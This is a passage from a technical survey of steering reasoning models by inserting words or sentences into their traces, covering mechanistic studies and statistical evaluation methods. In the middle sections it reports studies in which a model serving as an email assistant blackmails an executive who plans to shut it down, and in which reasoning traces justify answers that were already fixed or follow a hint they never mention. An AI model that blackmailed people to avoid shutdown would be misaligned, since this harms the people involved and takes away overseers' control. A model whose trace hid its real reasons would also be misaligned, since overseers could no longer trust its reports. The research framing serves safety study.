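The sentence about intent did best on all three models, so its content matters. It was fully effective only on Qwen3.5-9B. On Qwen3-8B, it missed the researchers' target of restoring half of the loss, and its lead over the "strict meaning" sentence is small for a test with only about 30 items. It also lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on indirect answers from 83.5% to 78.2%. The "careful reasoning" sentence lowered that accuracy to 77.5%, which suggests that the drop came from inserting a sentence at all.

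### What the attention maps show

The Thinking Intervention paper attributes its results to how the model distributes its attention. It compares two versions of one harmful request to R1-Distill-14B. The model reasoned its way to a harmful answer when the prompt included "You are a safe assistant", but refused when its reasoning trace began with "I am a safe assistant". In the model's final layer, later reasoning tokens gave much more attention to the sentence in the trace than to the one in the prompt.

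As in the Mid-Think experiments, high attention to a token doesn't prove that the token causes the behaviour or show what information the layer takes from it. The example also has other possible explanations. The sentence in the trace is closer to the tokens that follow, and models often attend more to recent text. The refusal is short, so the inserted sentence makes up a large part of it, while the harmful response contains a long trace that also receives attention. One example from one layer can't separate these causes.

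Li, Yu and colleagues offer broader evidence. They marked the words of each prompt that state a rule, and averaged the attention these words received over all layers while the model wrote its answer:

`ᾱ(t) = (1/L) · Σ_l (1/|C|) · Σ_(j in C) a_j(l, t)`.

Here `C` is the set of marked tokens, `L` is the number of layers, and `a_j(l, t)` is the attention to token `j` in layer `l` at step `t`. Attention to the rules was usually lower when the model had reasoned first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, attention fell further on prompts where reasoning made the model break a rule than on those where reasoning helped, especially in the early and middle layers.

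Some of that drop is automatic. The attention weights at each step add up to 1, so a long trace leaves less for every token in the prompt. But this can't easily explain why some responses follow the instructions and others don't, because the researchers found no meaningful link between reasoning length and how well the model followed instructions. Their results make it plausible that repeating a rule inside the trace helps by increasing the model's attention to it. An experimenter could test that directly by inserting the rule and then blocking later tokens from attending to it.

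### Limits of an inserted instruction

Deciding what to insert is easy when the user has stated the rules and another model can copy them out, as in the IFEval experiment, but harder when the model might make a mistake that nobody foresaw. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) shows how much the content matters for a model that reasons in words before it draws a picture. The prompts describe their subjects indirectly, such as "a bird embodying French heritage". The model scored 1.27 with its own 131 words of reasoning, 0.83 with filler of the same length, and 0.88 with no reasoning. It scored 1.24 with one sentence from another model and 1.51 with the benchmark's own description of the right picture. A short insertion can therefore replace a whole trace, but it works best when whoever writes it already knows the answer.

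A model can also state a rule and then break it. With the rules inserted at the start of every IFEval trace and a reminder in the prompt, R1-Distill-7B still broke at least one rule in 37% of its responses. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a related failure in which models given altered versions of well-known puzzles ignored or changed the user's conditions and went back to the familiar solution. Where a program can check the finished answer against a rule, that check is therefore more reliable than a sentence in the trace.

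Inserting text also makes the trace weaker evidence of the model's own reasons. If the operator starts a trace with "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas", a reader can't tell whether the model would have noticed the rule itself. If a refusal follows an inserted "I am a safe assistant", a reader can't tell whether the model would have refused without it. The model's next sentences may repeat or build on the inserted one, so removing the operator's words afterwards doesn't recover the trace the model would have written alone. Anyone who keeps traces for review should record which words the operator added, and keep some traces from the same model without insertions for comparison. Reviewers should also know who could edit the trace, since the same access can be misused to weaken a model's safeguards.

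## Why a word can change the course of reasoning

How far an operator can steer a model's reasoning depends on what the inserted words do inside the model. "Wait" might trigger a habit of checking, or it might help only because the model then writes more. It might also do very little if the model has already settled on an answer. Researchers have looked for evidence of each possibility by reading models' activations, planting errors in their text, and comparing inserted sentences with ones the models wrote themselves.

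### Three explanations

The learned-routine explanation is that "Wait" usually came before a check or a change of approach in the model's training text, so injecting the word makes such a step more likely. If this is right, the effect should depend on both the choice of word and the model's training.

According to the extra-text explanation, an injected word helps mainly by making the model write more. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace gives it more computation before it answers. If this explanation is right, any word that keeps the model writing should help about equally.

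According to the prior-decision explanation, the model's internal state already contains the decision to reconsider, or even the final answer, and "wait" only makes it visible. If so, researchers should be able to read the decision from the model's state before the word appears, and inserting the word where the model was not about to reconsider should change little.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same trace, but extra text alone can't fully explain the effect. When Muennighoff and colleagues prevented s1-32B from ending its trace but added no word, it did worse than when they let it stop.

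The prior-decision explanation also has a limit, because an inserted "Wait" affects later tokens exactly as it would if the model had picked it at the same point. However, a model tends to write "wait" where the preceding text makes a check likely, while an operator can insert it anywhere, so good results after a model's own "wait"s don't show that inserted ones will work as well elsewhere.

### "Wait" before and after the answer becomes likely

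*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely models were to start a new paragraph with particular words. R1-Distill-32B gave "Wait" an average probability of 25.75% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.40% in those that ended in a right one. For "Therefore", the figures were 1.60% and 4.14%. The 7B and 14B models in the same series had similar lists of words, but QwQ-32B, which was trained differently, relied more on "Alternatively". This fits the learned-routine explanation, since the choice of words varied more with training than with size.

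They then cut traces at successive points, had the model answer, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer. For an answer with digits `d_1` to `d_T`, this is

`P(answer) = P(d_1) · P(d_2 | d_1) · … · P(d_T | d_1, …, d_(T−1))`.

Suppose the answer is 408. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "4", then 0.8 to "0" and 0.95 to "8", the probability that it writes 408 is their product, about 0.68.

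This probability often jumped suddenly instead of climbing steadily. The researchers placed the jump where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four. They called a "wait" before the jump a rethink and one after it a recall. After a rethink, the model often raised a new consideration, as in "Wait, but in this case", while after a recall it often checked an answer it had already reached.

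DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B, a successor to s1, was trained on about 1,000. The s1.1 model wrote about 1.5 times as many "wait"s before the jump in the answer's probability. But R1-Distill-32B was about four times as likely to follow a "wait" with a rise of more than 80 points in that probability within 384 tokens. From its small training set, s1.1 seems to have learned to write the word more than to make good use of it.

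These comparisons are correlational, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. They labelled each "wait" by its position relative to the jump, regardless of what the model wrote next, and in a trace with many "wait"s, one will usually be close to the jump by chance. Still, the distinction helps explain the mixed results of budget forcing. An added "Wait" gives the model another attempt if it hasn't yet jumped to the correct answer, but if it has, the word can only lead it to confirm that answer or abandon it.

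The researchers also blocked words directly and averaged accuracy over AIME24, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500.

| Model | Nothing blocked | Words linked to right answers blocked | Words linked to wrong answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 81.0% | 80.2% | 77.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 74.7% | 73.2% | 70.1% |
| s1.1-32B | 70.2% | 74.9% | 71.2% |

The words linked to wrong answers, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", were more useful than the others to the two models with more training. This supports the learned-routine explanation and suggests that these models write such words in response to trouble. But the models lost less than five points without these words, so most of the reasoning still worked, as it often did in the NoWait experiments.

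### The model's state just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied what leads R1-Distill-Llama-8B to write "wait". They trained a crosscoder on this model and the base Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to make it. A crosscoder breaks down the values inside two related models into a shared list of features, which are patterns that are active in some texts and absent in most. It found 32,768 features at layer 15.

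The researchers took 620 traces, cut each one just before its first "wait", and estimated how much each feature contributed to the word's probability:

`m_j = P(wait) − P(wait | feature j set to zero)`.

A positive `m_j` means the feature makes "wait" more likely. Switching off every feature in turn would have taken too long, so the researchers used a linear approximation. They kept the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most.

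Next, the researchers strengthened or weakened one feature at a time while the model looked for three primes that add up to 100. When they weakened features that promote "wait", the word disappeared. Strengthening these features often made the model repeat "wait" endlessly. Strengthening features that suppress the word had more varied effects. Some sent the model back to its initial approach, while others made it express uncertainty or wrap up its answer.

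The state before "wait" therefore contains information about the kind of step to come, which supports a modest form of the prior-decision explanation. The evidence doesn't show that this state determines what follows, because the researchers kept adjusting the feature at every new token. The continuations also came from a single problem.

Changing the kind of step did not reliably improve the answers. The model had solved 81 of 100 MATH500 problems before the researchers strengthened each of four features, one at a time, for the first 100 tokens. It then solved 84, 81 and 79 with the three features that suppress "wait", and 61 with the one that promotes it. All four made the typical response 21% to 45% longer, so the extra text did not help by itself.

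Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, looked for the moments when a model's state has most to do with the right answer. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For each token in a trace, they estimated it between the model's state and the state produced by reading the reference solution. They counted a value `m_t` as a peak if

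`m_t > Q3 + 1.5 · (Q3 − Q1)`,

where a quarter of the values in the trace lie below `Q1` and a quarter above `Q3`. In six reasoning models, peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens. The words at the peaks included "So", "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore". The corresponding models without reasoning training had weaker peaks.

The researchers conclude that these words are crucial to reasoning. But they define the state at each step as the one computed from the tokens before it, so the information is already there when the model is about to write "Wait", and the word can't have produced it. The peaks are therefore better evidence for a prior decision than for the word's effect.

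Qian and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, based on an upper limit for the chance of a wrong answer:

`P(error) ≤ ½ · [H(y) − Σ_j I(y; h_j | h_<j)]`.

Here `H(y)` is the initial uncertainty about the answer, and each term of the sum is the information that state `h_j` adds to all the earlier states. However, the researchers measured each state by itself. If ten peaks contain the same information, it counts only once in the sum, so frequent peaks need not mean fewer errors. The traces they analysed averaged only 490 to 512 tokens, which suggests a cutoff at 512. If so, the peaks cover only the opening of many longer traces.

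In a more direct test, the researchers blocked the words found at the peaks. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell substantially, while blocking the same number of other tokens had little effect. If they drew those other tokens from the whole vocabulary, the model would rarely write most of them anyway, and blocking equally common words would be a fairer comparison. They also appended words from the peaks when R1-Distill-Llama-8B had finished. On GSM8K, this kept accuracy rising beyond a budget of 1,024 tokens, where the unmodified model had levelled off. But they did not compare these words with unrelated ones, so the extra text alone could explain the gain.

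### The same error in the model's text and the user's

Tsui's blind-spot test, Self-Correction Bench, gives stronger evidence that a word can trigger a skill the model already has. The errors in the test come from 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school problems with a planted mistake, and 448 problems with real mistakes from model-written solutions.

For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered the trivial questions correctly 90.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 46.2% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot was therefore `1 − 46.2/90.6`, or 49%. On the two harder sets, it was only 13% and 0.5%. Most reasoning models had small blind spots, unlike the models without reasoning training.

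Tsui then took several models that had no reasoning training or had their thinking mode turned off, appended "Wait" after the error, and compared them with their reasoning counterparts. The table shows average accuracy over the three sets.

| Model | Error left alone | "Wait" after the error | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
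| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Adding one word closed most of the gap with the reasoning models, and in one case all of it. Training had a similar effect when Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces that included corrections, which shrank its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of those traces were not about mathematics, although most of the test problems were. The model seems to have learned to correct errors in general, as the learned-routine explanation predicts.

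Tsui also tested whether "Wait" makes a model treat its own text as someone else's. He averaged the difference between the model's internal values when the error was its own and when it was the user's. Subtracting this difference made Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B correct more of their own errors, and the effect grew as he raised the strength of the subtraction from 1 to 3. Appending "Wait" shifted the models' internal values in the same direction, but by only 0.09 and 0.01 respectively on that scale, so the word must work mainly in another way. Tsui suggests that the models learned from ordinary text that words like "Wait" come before a second look, but he has not tested this.

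The benefit in ordinary use is probably much smaller. Models often ended their reply right after the planted error, so part of the gain may come from making them continue. Preventing the model from ending its reply, without adding a word, would separate this effect from that of the word itself. Planted errors are also easier to notice than the ones models make themselves. When Tsui presented models with errors they had made and missed, as if the user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. "Wait" can't do much about errors like these, which the model doesn't recognise even in someone else's text.

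### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Longer insertions have a different problem, because a model can carry on as if they weren't there. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a test where a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and in some responses it tries to blackmail him. A related scenario tests whether the model exposes private information as a whistleblower.

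The researchers inserted sentences meant to make the model reconsider, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some by hand and took others from another model's traces or from a different trace by the same model. They got the rest by resampling, which meant generating many continuations from the chosen point and keeping those that expressed the intended meaning.

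The table shows how often the model ignored an inserted sentence and how often it changed its plan, judged from the 128 characters on either side of the insertion. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored / changed plan | Whistleblowing: ignored / changed plan | Mathematics: ignored / changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
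| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

The final decisions differed much more. Sentences from the first three sources barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or whistleblowing, while some kinds of resampled sentence reduced the rate by up to 100%. Yet in the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones. Much of the difference must therefore arise later in the trace, probably because the model returns to its old plan or finds another harmful one.

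In one example, the model was considering the executive's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considered reporting the affair instead, so that the company would remove him. The question made the model look for another approach but gave it no reason to prefer a harmless one.

After a sentence is inserted, the rest of the trace still influences the next token, including the model's goals, the facts it has collected and its half-formed plan. "Actually, I'm not sure about this" gives no reason for doubt, so the most likely continuation may be the next step of the plan. A resampled sentence usually responds to something in the passage. For example, "However, that's speculative" followed a plan that depended on a guess about who had the passcode. Reasoning models have also learned to correct text that looks wrong, so they may well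 correct an inserted sentence that doesn't fit.

Making each word probable is not enough to give an inserted sentence as much effect as a resampled one. Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write sentences while it could see the model's token probabilities, and these sentences still had less effect.

Deleting a sentence can fail for the same reason. The researchers counted how many times they had to resample a trace before a deleted idea stopped coming back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly affected the decision to blackmail. Important planning statements took more rounds to remove, and removing them affected the decision more. The remaining text still implied the plan, so the model kept writing it back in.

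Text can still strongly influence reasoning when it fits. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its opening sentences into a new trace for the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual.

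The model was not given the hint in these runs, so the hint's influence must have come through the copied sentences. This is strong evidence against the idea that a trace only records decisions made elsewhere. No single sentence accounted for most of the effect, which may be why the model seldom corrected the bias.

Mathematics is a partial exception to the weakness of handwritten text. The models ignored handwritten sentences there less often than any other kind, perhaps because a prompt to recheck a calculation makes sense almost anywhere. Most tests of injected phrases use mathematics problems, so they may overstate how effective the phrases would be in open-ended decisions.

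### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Injecting a word can do less to change a model's answer if the model has already settled on one. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether five small chat models settle on answers to yes-or-no questions before reasoning. They averaged each model's internal values just before its reasoning, separately for questions it went on to answer "yes" and "no". They used the difference between the two averages as a probe, a simple tool for predicting the answer from the model's internal state.

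The probe's score is how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social norms, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles, where reasoning generally helped accuracy most. Pushing the model's state along the probe's direction often flipped the answer, and more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. The model sometimes made up a fact to support its new answer, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

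Reasoning could still change these early answers. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on the anachronism questions with dots, at most 14% of answers changed, but when they replaced it with reasoning toward the wrong answer, 52% to 78% changed. The models didn't need their reasoning to answer, but they often followed misleading reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, the probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and pushing the model's state hardly changed its answers.

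Reasoning models seem to make some decisions early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether such models would call an external tool, in some cases before the models had written any reasoning tokens. Changing the models' internal activations flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. The new reasoning trace often justified the flipped decision instead of resisting it.

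The difficulty of the question seems to matter most. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b through their traces using three methods: a probe, forced early answers, and a second model that read only the text. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions are mostly factual, the probe could often identify the final answer from the start, well before it was clear from the text. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved as the trace went on. More of the answer is therefore decided during the reasoning on harder questions, which gives an inserted word more opportunity to change it.

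Boppana and colleagues also counted reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking in R1's MMLU-Redux traces. These made up 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout and 4.5% in the others. They write in their summary that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the model's belief shifts a lot, but this overstates a roughly twofold difference. The order of events also differed between models. On MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction in R1 and to come before one in gpt-oss-120b. Neither the learned-routine nor the prior-decision explanation predicts both patterns.

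Probes can also mislead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) applied a similar test to a smaller reasoning model. A quarter of the way through the trace, its probe identified the final answer 29.4% of the time, barely above the 26.7% achieved by always guessing the most common answer. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would later reject, the probe picked that option 79.4% of the time and the final answer only 30.3%. A probe may therefore detect what the model is about to write rather than what it has decided. The paper treats this second result as auxiliary evidence because the first test found no early answer, and it doesn't extend the result to reasoning models in general because a control test failed. Its probe also read only a short stretch of text, so it was weaker than the one Boppana and colleagues used.

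### What this means for control

Changing a model's internal values lets an operator strengthen or weaken a tendency by degrees, without adding a sentence that the model might contradict. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, found parts of R1-Distill-1.5B whose activity predicted steps containing words like "Wait" and "Alternatively". On one problem that normally took 17 steps, weakening this activity cut the trace to 12 steps and strengthening it lengthened the trace to 45, with the right answer each time. But this method requires access to the model's inner layers, a new calibration for each model, and a carefully chosen strength. With Tsui's adjustment, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on trivial questions reached 48.6% at a lower strength but fell back to 27.3% at a strength of 5. Injecting a phrase requires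 only access to the text, and the phrase can state a particular fact or rule, which a general push toward checking can't.

A combination of the learned-routine and prior-decision explanations fits the evidence best. A word makes a familiar kind of step more likely, but the text so far largely determines whether that step changes anything. An operator therefore has more control over whether the model checks its work than over what it concludes. To influence the conclusion, the inserted text has to give the model something specific, such as a step to recompute or a condition it has overlooked.

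Before inserting a handwritten sentence, an operator can sample perhaps twenty continuations from the same point. If some already go in the desired direction, keeping one is likely to work better than writing a substitute, at least for decisions like those in the blackmail test. If none do, a general expression of doubt will probably have little lasting effect, so the operator can instead insert a concrete reason or go back to an earlier point in the trace, before the model had built so much on its plan.

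## Testing whether an intervention helped

Many of the gains in the earlier sections are only a few more problems solved on a small test, and some probably came from a tight output limit. To test whether an intervention helps, an operator has to set the conditions in advance, compare the intervention with alternatives that use less compute, and include enough questions.

### A test procedure

1. Fix everything except the intervention: the model, prompt, sampling settings, serving software, hardware and answer checker. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran the same models on five computer clusters, and one model's AIME24 score varied by up to 8 points. Set a generous output limit and count the responses that reach it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, allowed 81,920 tokens for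 competition mathematics, and 16% of gpt-oss-20b's high-effort responses still hit the limit.

2. Tune the timing, as well as the phrase, on questions kept apart from the test. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested two models that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning, and found that their gains on AIME24 did not carry over significantly to AIME25. A phrase picked for its AIME24 score carries the same risk.

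3. Run the controls in the table below on the same questions.

4. Repeat every condition with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the random draws. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten for a test as small as AIME24. Lowering the temperature to make the runs agree is no substitute, because it changes the behaviour under test.

5. Compare the conditions question by question, and report the full cost next to the accuracy.

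| Control | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | Whether the intervention changes the score at all |
| The same request in the prompt | Whether it needs to be in the trace |
| The same trigger with no string added | Whether the words matter, or only the forced continuation |
| A vote among independent samples at equal token cost | Whether the tokens would do more good elsewhere |

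For a method that shortens reasoning, a forced close at the same average length is a useful fifth control.

To keep the vote within a token budget, *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) draws stored responses at random until the next one would exceed the budget, and averages the accuracy over many such draws. Two methods with the same cap may still use different numbers of tokens, because one may stop well before reaching it, so *BOSS* (2026) also compares methods at similar average token use. Its method scored 0.2 points lower than one competing method at about 2,500 tokens and 1.4 points higher than another at about 3,850.

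Voting can also be a weak baseline. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 40% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) shows that accuracy over a whole test can rise, fall or change direction as the number of votes grows. Hariri and colleagues took 80 responses per question from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, and voting raised accuracy only from 75.56% to 78.33%. Picking the response with the highest average token log-probability lowered accuracy to 65.83%, so other methods that select text by the model's confidence could lower it too.

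In a small test, one or two problems can decide which method scores higher, as results from Iacobacci and colleagues show. With 24,000 thinking tokens on AIME24, a vote among three traces solved one problem fewer than a single long trace with Qwen3-8B, two more with Qwen3-4B, and one fewer with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The paper also defines the budget as a maximum in one place and a minimum in another, so the methods may not have used equal numbers of tokens.

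### The metrics from s1

Muennighoff and colleagues proposed three metrics for methods that control how long a model thinks. Let `A` be a set of runs on the same test, `a` the number of thinking tokens in a run, and `f(a)` its accuracy. Then

`Control = (1/|A|) · Σ I(a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max)`

`Scaling = average of (f(b) − f(a)) / (b − a) over all pairs of runs with b > a`

`Performance = max f(a)`

`I` is 1 when a run stays within its limits and 0 when it does not. Here is an invented set of three runs:

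| Invented run | Token limit | Tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace cut short | 2,000 | 2,000 | 30% |
| Model stops by itself | 4,500 | 4,000 | 50% |
| Two "Wait"s added | 7,000 | 8,000 | 46% |

Two of the three runs stayed within their limits, so control is 67%. The three slopes are 10 points per thousand tokens from the first run to the second, −1 from the second to the third, and 2.7 from the first to the third. Their average, 3.9, is the scaling score. Performance is 50%.

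The scaling score is positive even though "Wait" made the model worse. Only the slope of −1 measures the effect of "Wait". The steep first slope comes from cutting the model off, as Wu pointed out about the original s1 curve. A high scaling score also doesn't mean high accuracy. In the s1 experiments, prompts that asked for short or long thinking had a scaling score of 25, based on only two runs, while budget forcing had a score of 15. But the best accuracy was 36.7% with those prompts and 56.7% with budget forcing.

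The Performance metric takes the best of several noisy scores, so a method with more runs is more likely to get a high score by chance. The Control metric counts whole runs, so a run with an acceptable average length can still contain some very long traces. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds two useful measures, the number of incomplete responses and the average output length. None of these metrics includes an estimate of uncertainty.

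### How much of a gain could be chance

AIME24 has 30 problems, so a rise from 50.0% to 53.3% is one more correct answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score `p` on `n` independent questions as

`SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)`.

A score of 50% on 30 questions has a standard error of 9.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 32% to 68%. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two sets of training data, the results on AIME24 differed by one problem, and the interval they calculated for that difference ran from −13.3 to +20.0 points.

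Some of the uncertainty in a test score comes from which questions are in the test, and some from which answers the model samples. Repeated runs reduce only the second part. Over ten runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues, R1-Distill-1.5B's AIME24 score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. An average of ten such runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points. So after ten runs with the intervention and ten without, a 3-point gain could still be due to chance, even for an operator who cares only about the 30 problems in AIME24.

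Hochlehnert and colleagues also mention standard deviations of up to 15 points. Independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a true standard deviation above about 9 points, so the 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports a result closer to the 4.8-point figure. Its model's average AIME24 score over eight responses per problem still had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across 16 repeats.

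### Counting the answers that changed

Comparing two conditions on the same questions gives a more precise result than comparing their totals. Let `w` be the number of answers that change from wrong to right and `r` the number that change from right to wrong. With one response per question in each condition,

`gain = (w − r)/n`

`SE = √(w + r − (w − r)²/n) / n`.

The table applies this to two invented phrases tested on 200 questions.

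| Invented phrase | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 | 3 points | 2.9 points | −2.7 to +8.7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 3 points | 1.2 points | +0.6 to +5.4 |

Phrases A and B both produce a net gain of six correct answers, but the evidence for B is much stronger. If a phrase had no effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to become right or wrong. A split at least as uneven as A's 20 to 14 would then happen about 39% of the time, and one as uneven as B's 6 to 0 about 3% of the time.

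Two runs of the unmodified model will also disagree on some questions. An operator can compare the model with itself to see how many answers change because of sampling alone, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does in its null test. When adding "Wait" at the end of a trace, an operator can do better still by recording the model's answer at the point where it would first have stopped, then continuing the same trace. Both answers then share their earlier reasoning, which removes much of the random variation.

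The number of questions needed to detect a gain is approximately

`n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / gain²`,

where `V` is the variance of the difference on a single question. The constants allow a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect and give an 80% chance of detecting a real one. In a paired test, `V` is the share of answers that change minus the square of the gain. For a gain of 3 points:

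| Assumption | V | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of answers improve and 1% get worse | 0.049 | about 430 |
| 9% improve and 6% get worse | 0.149 | about 1,300 |
| `V = p(1 − p)`, with `p` at 50% | 0.25 | about 2,200 |
| Different questions for each condition | 0.50 | about 4,400 |

The third row uses a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which found that the rule fits many tests when the two conditions are different models. An injected phrase often leaves most answers unchanged, so one of the first two rows may be more realistic. Even 430 questions is more than 14 times the size of AIME24. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, just enough for the second row.

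Sampling several responses per question makes smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by about 8 points for a paired comparison to be statistically significant. Averaging over many responses lowers that to between 2 and 4 points. Miller warns that treating the responses as separate questions makes the standard error too small. Averaging the responses within each question before comparing avoids this error. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this kind of analysis.

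### Counting the full cost

Papers often report the length of the final response, which leaves out much of the work. Hariri and colleagues divide the total into generation and evaluation:

`C_total = C_gen + C_signal + C_control + C_decision`.

The last three terms cover scoring the text, running the controller and choosing the final answer. Discarded text and any warm-up runs also count. The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical method that makes ten insertions, resuming the model after every 400 tokens.

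| Invented cost per question | Unmodified model | With intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the final response | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Of these, injected | 0 | 50 |
| Generated in discarded branches | 0 | 1,500 |
| Generated by a controller | 0 | 300 |
| Total generated | 6,000 | 5,750 |
| Trace tokens read again | 0 | up to 22,000 |

The response is a third shorter, but total generated tokens fall by only 4%. A server that stores nothing between requests must process the whole trace each time, for a total of 22,000 tokens (400 + 800 + ... + 4,000). A server that keeps the computed values processes little more than the new tokens. Inserting text in the middle of existing text, as ConciseHint does, takes more computation.

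These tokens differ in price and in the computation they require, so the operator should list each kind separately before converting them to money or computation. Hariri and colleagues also recommend reporting waiting time, throughput and peak memory separately from the total. The operator should measure waiting time on a server as busy as the one that will run the method.

### Comparing traces at the same length

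A shorter trace with a correct answer may mean that the model reasoned better, or only that it stopped sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, distinguished these possibilities by stopping paired runs on the same question after the same number of tokens. If a run had already finished, they kept its answer. Otherwise, they closed the trace and took the answer option the model rated most probable.

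One study tested Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects. A prompt that announced a token limit shortened the traces by 12% to 17%. At equal trace lengths, accuracy changed by only −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA and −0.9 to +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro.

An instruction to reason concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer early did better. After 512 tokens, accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 63.5% with the instruction and 59.7% without it, a gain of 3.8 points (95% interval 2.1 to 5.6). The share of runs that had finished correctly rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. Among pairs in which neither run had finished, the instruction still added 2.7 points, so it seems to have improved the unfinished reasoning too. After 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was 1.0 point and uncertain.

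Carlon and colleagues also tested the effort settings of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. When low- or medium-effort runs finished, their answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than those from high-effort runs stopped at the same length. At 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions on which only the lower-effort run had finished. When neither run had finished, the differences were small and none was clearly different from zero. High-effort runs could still reach higher final accuracy when allowed to finish.

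These experiments used prompts and trained settings, but the same method would work for injected phrases. It could be used to test whether AlphaOne's extra "wait"s improve the reasoning or the benefit comes from its forced ending. Comparisons between unfinished runs need caution at long lengths, because few questions remain and most are hard. Only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's GPQA traces were still running after 8,192 tokens.

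*ThinkJev* (2026) describes a way to collect answers at several reasoning lengths using less compute. The method copies one trace up to several different points, adds the same closing sentence to each copy, and reads the answer. One run can then replace separate runs at each length limit, provided the intervention doesn't depend on the limit.

### Replaying and repeating a test

Hariri and colleagues distinguish replaying a test exactly from repeating it and getting a statistically compatible result. A fixed seed helps with an exact replay but doesn't show how much the score would vary with new samples. Even greedy decoding may not replay exactly, because small numerical differences between processors or batches can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and every later token may then differ.

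To make a replay possible, an operator should save the raw traces, the position and wording of every insertion, the random seed for each response, and the software and hardware settings. Repeating the test means running the whole method again, including its stopping and selection rules. Recalculating an interval from the original responses leaves out the variation that new responses would add.

### Newer models and other tasks

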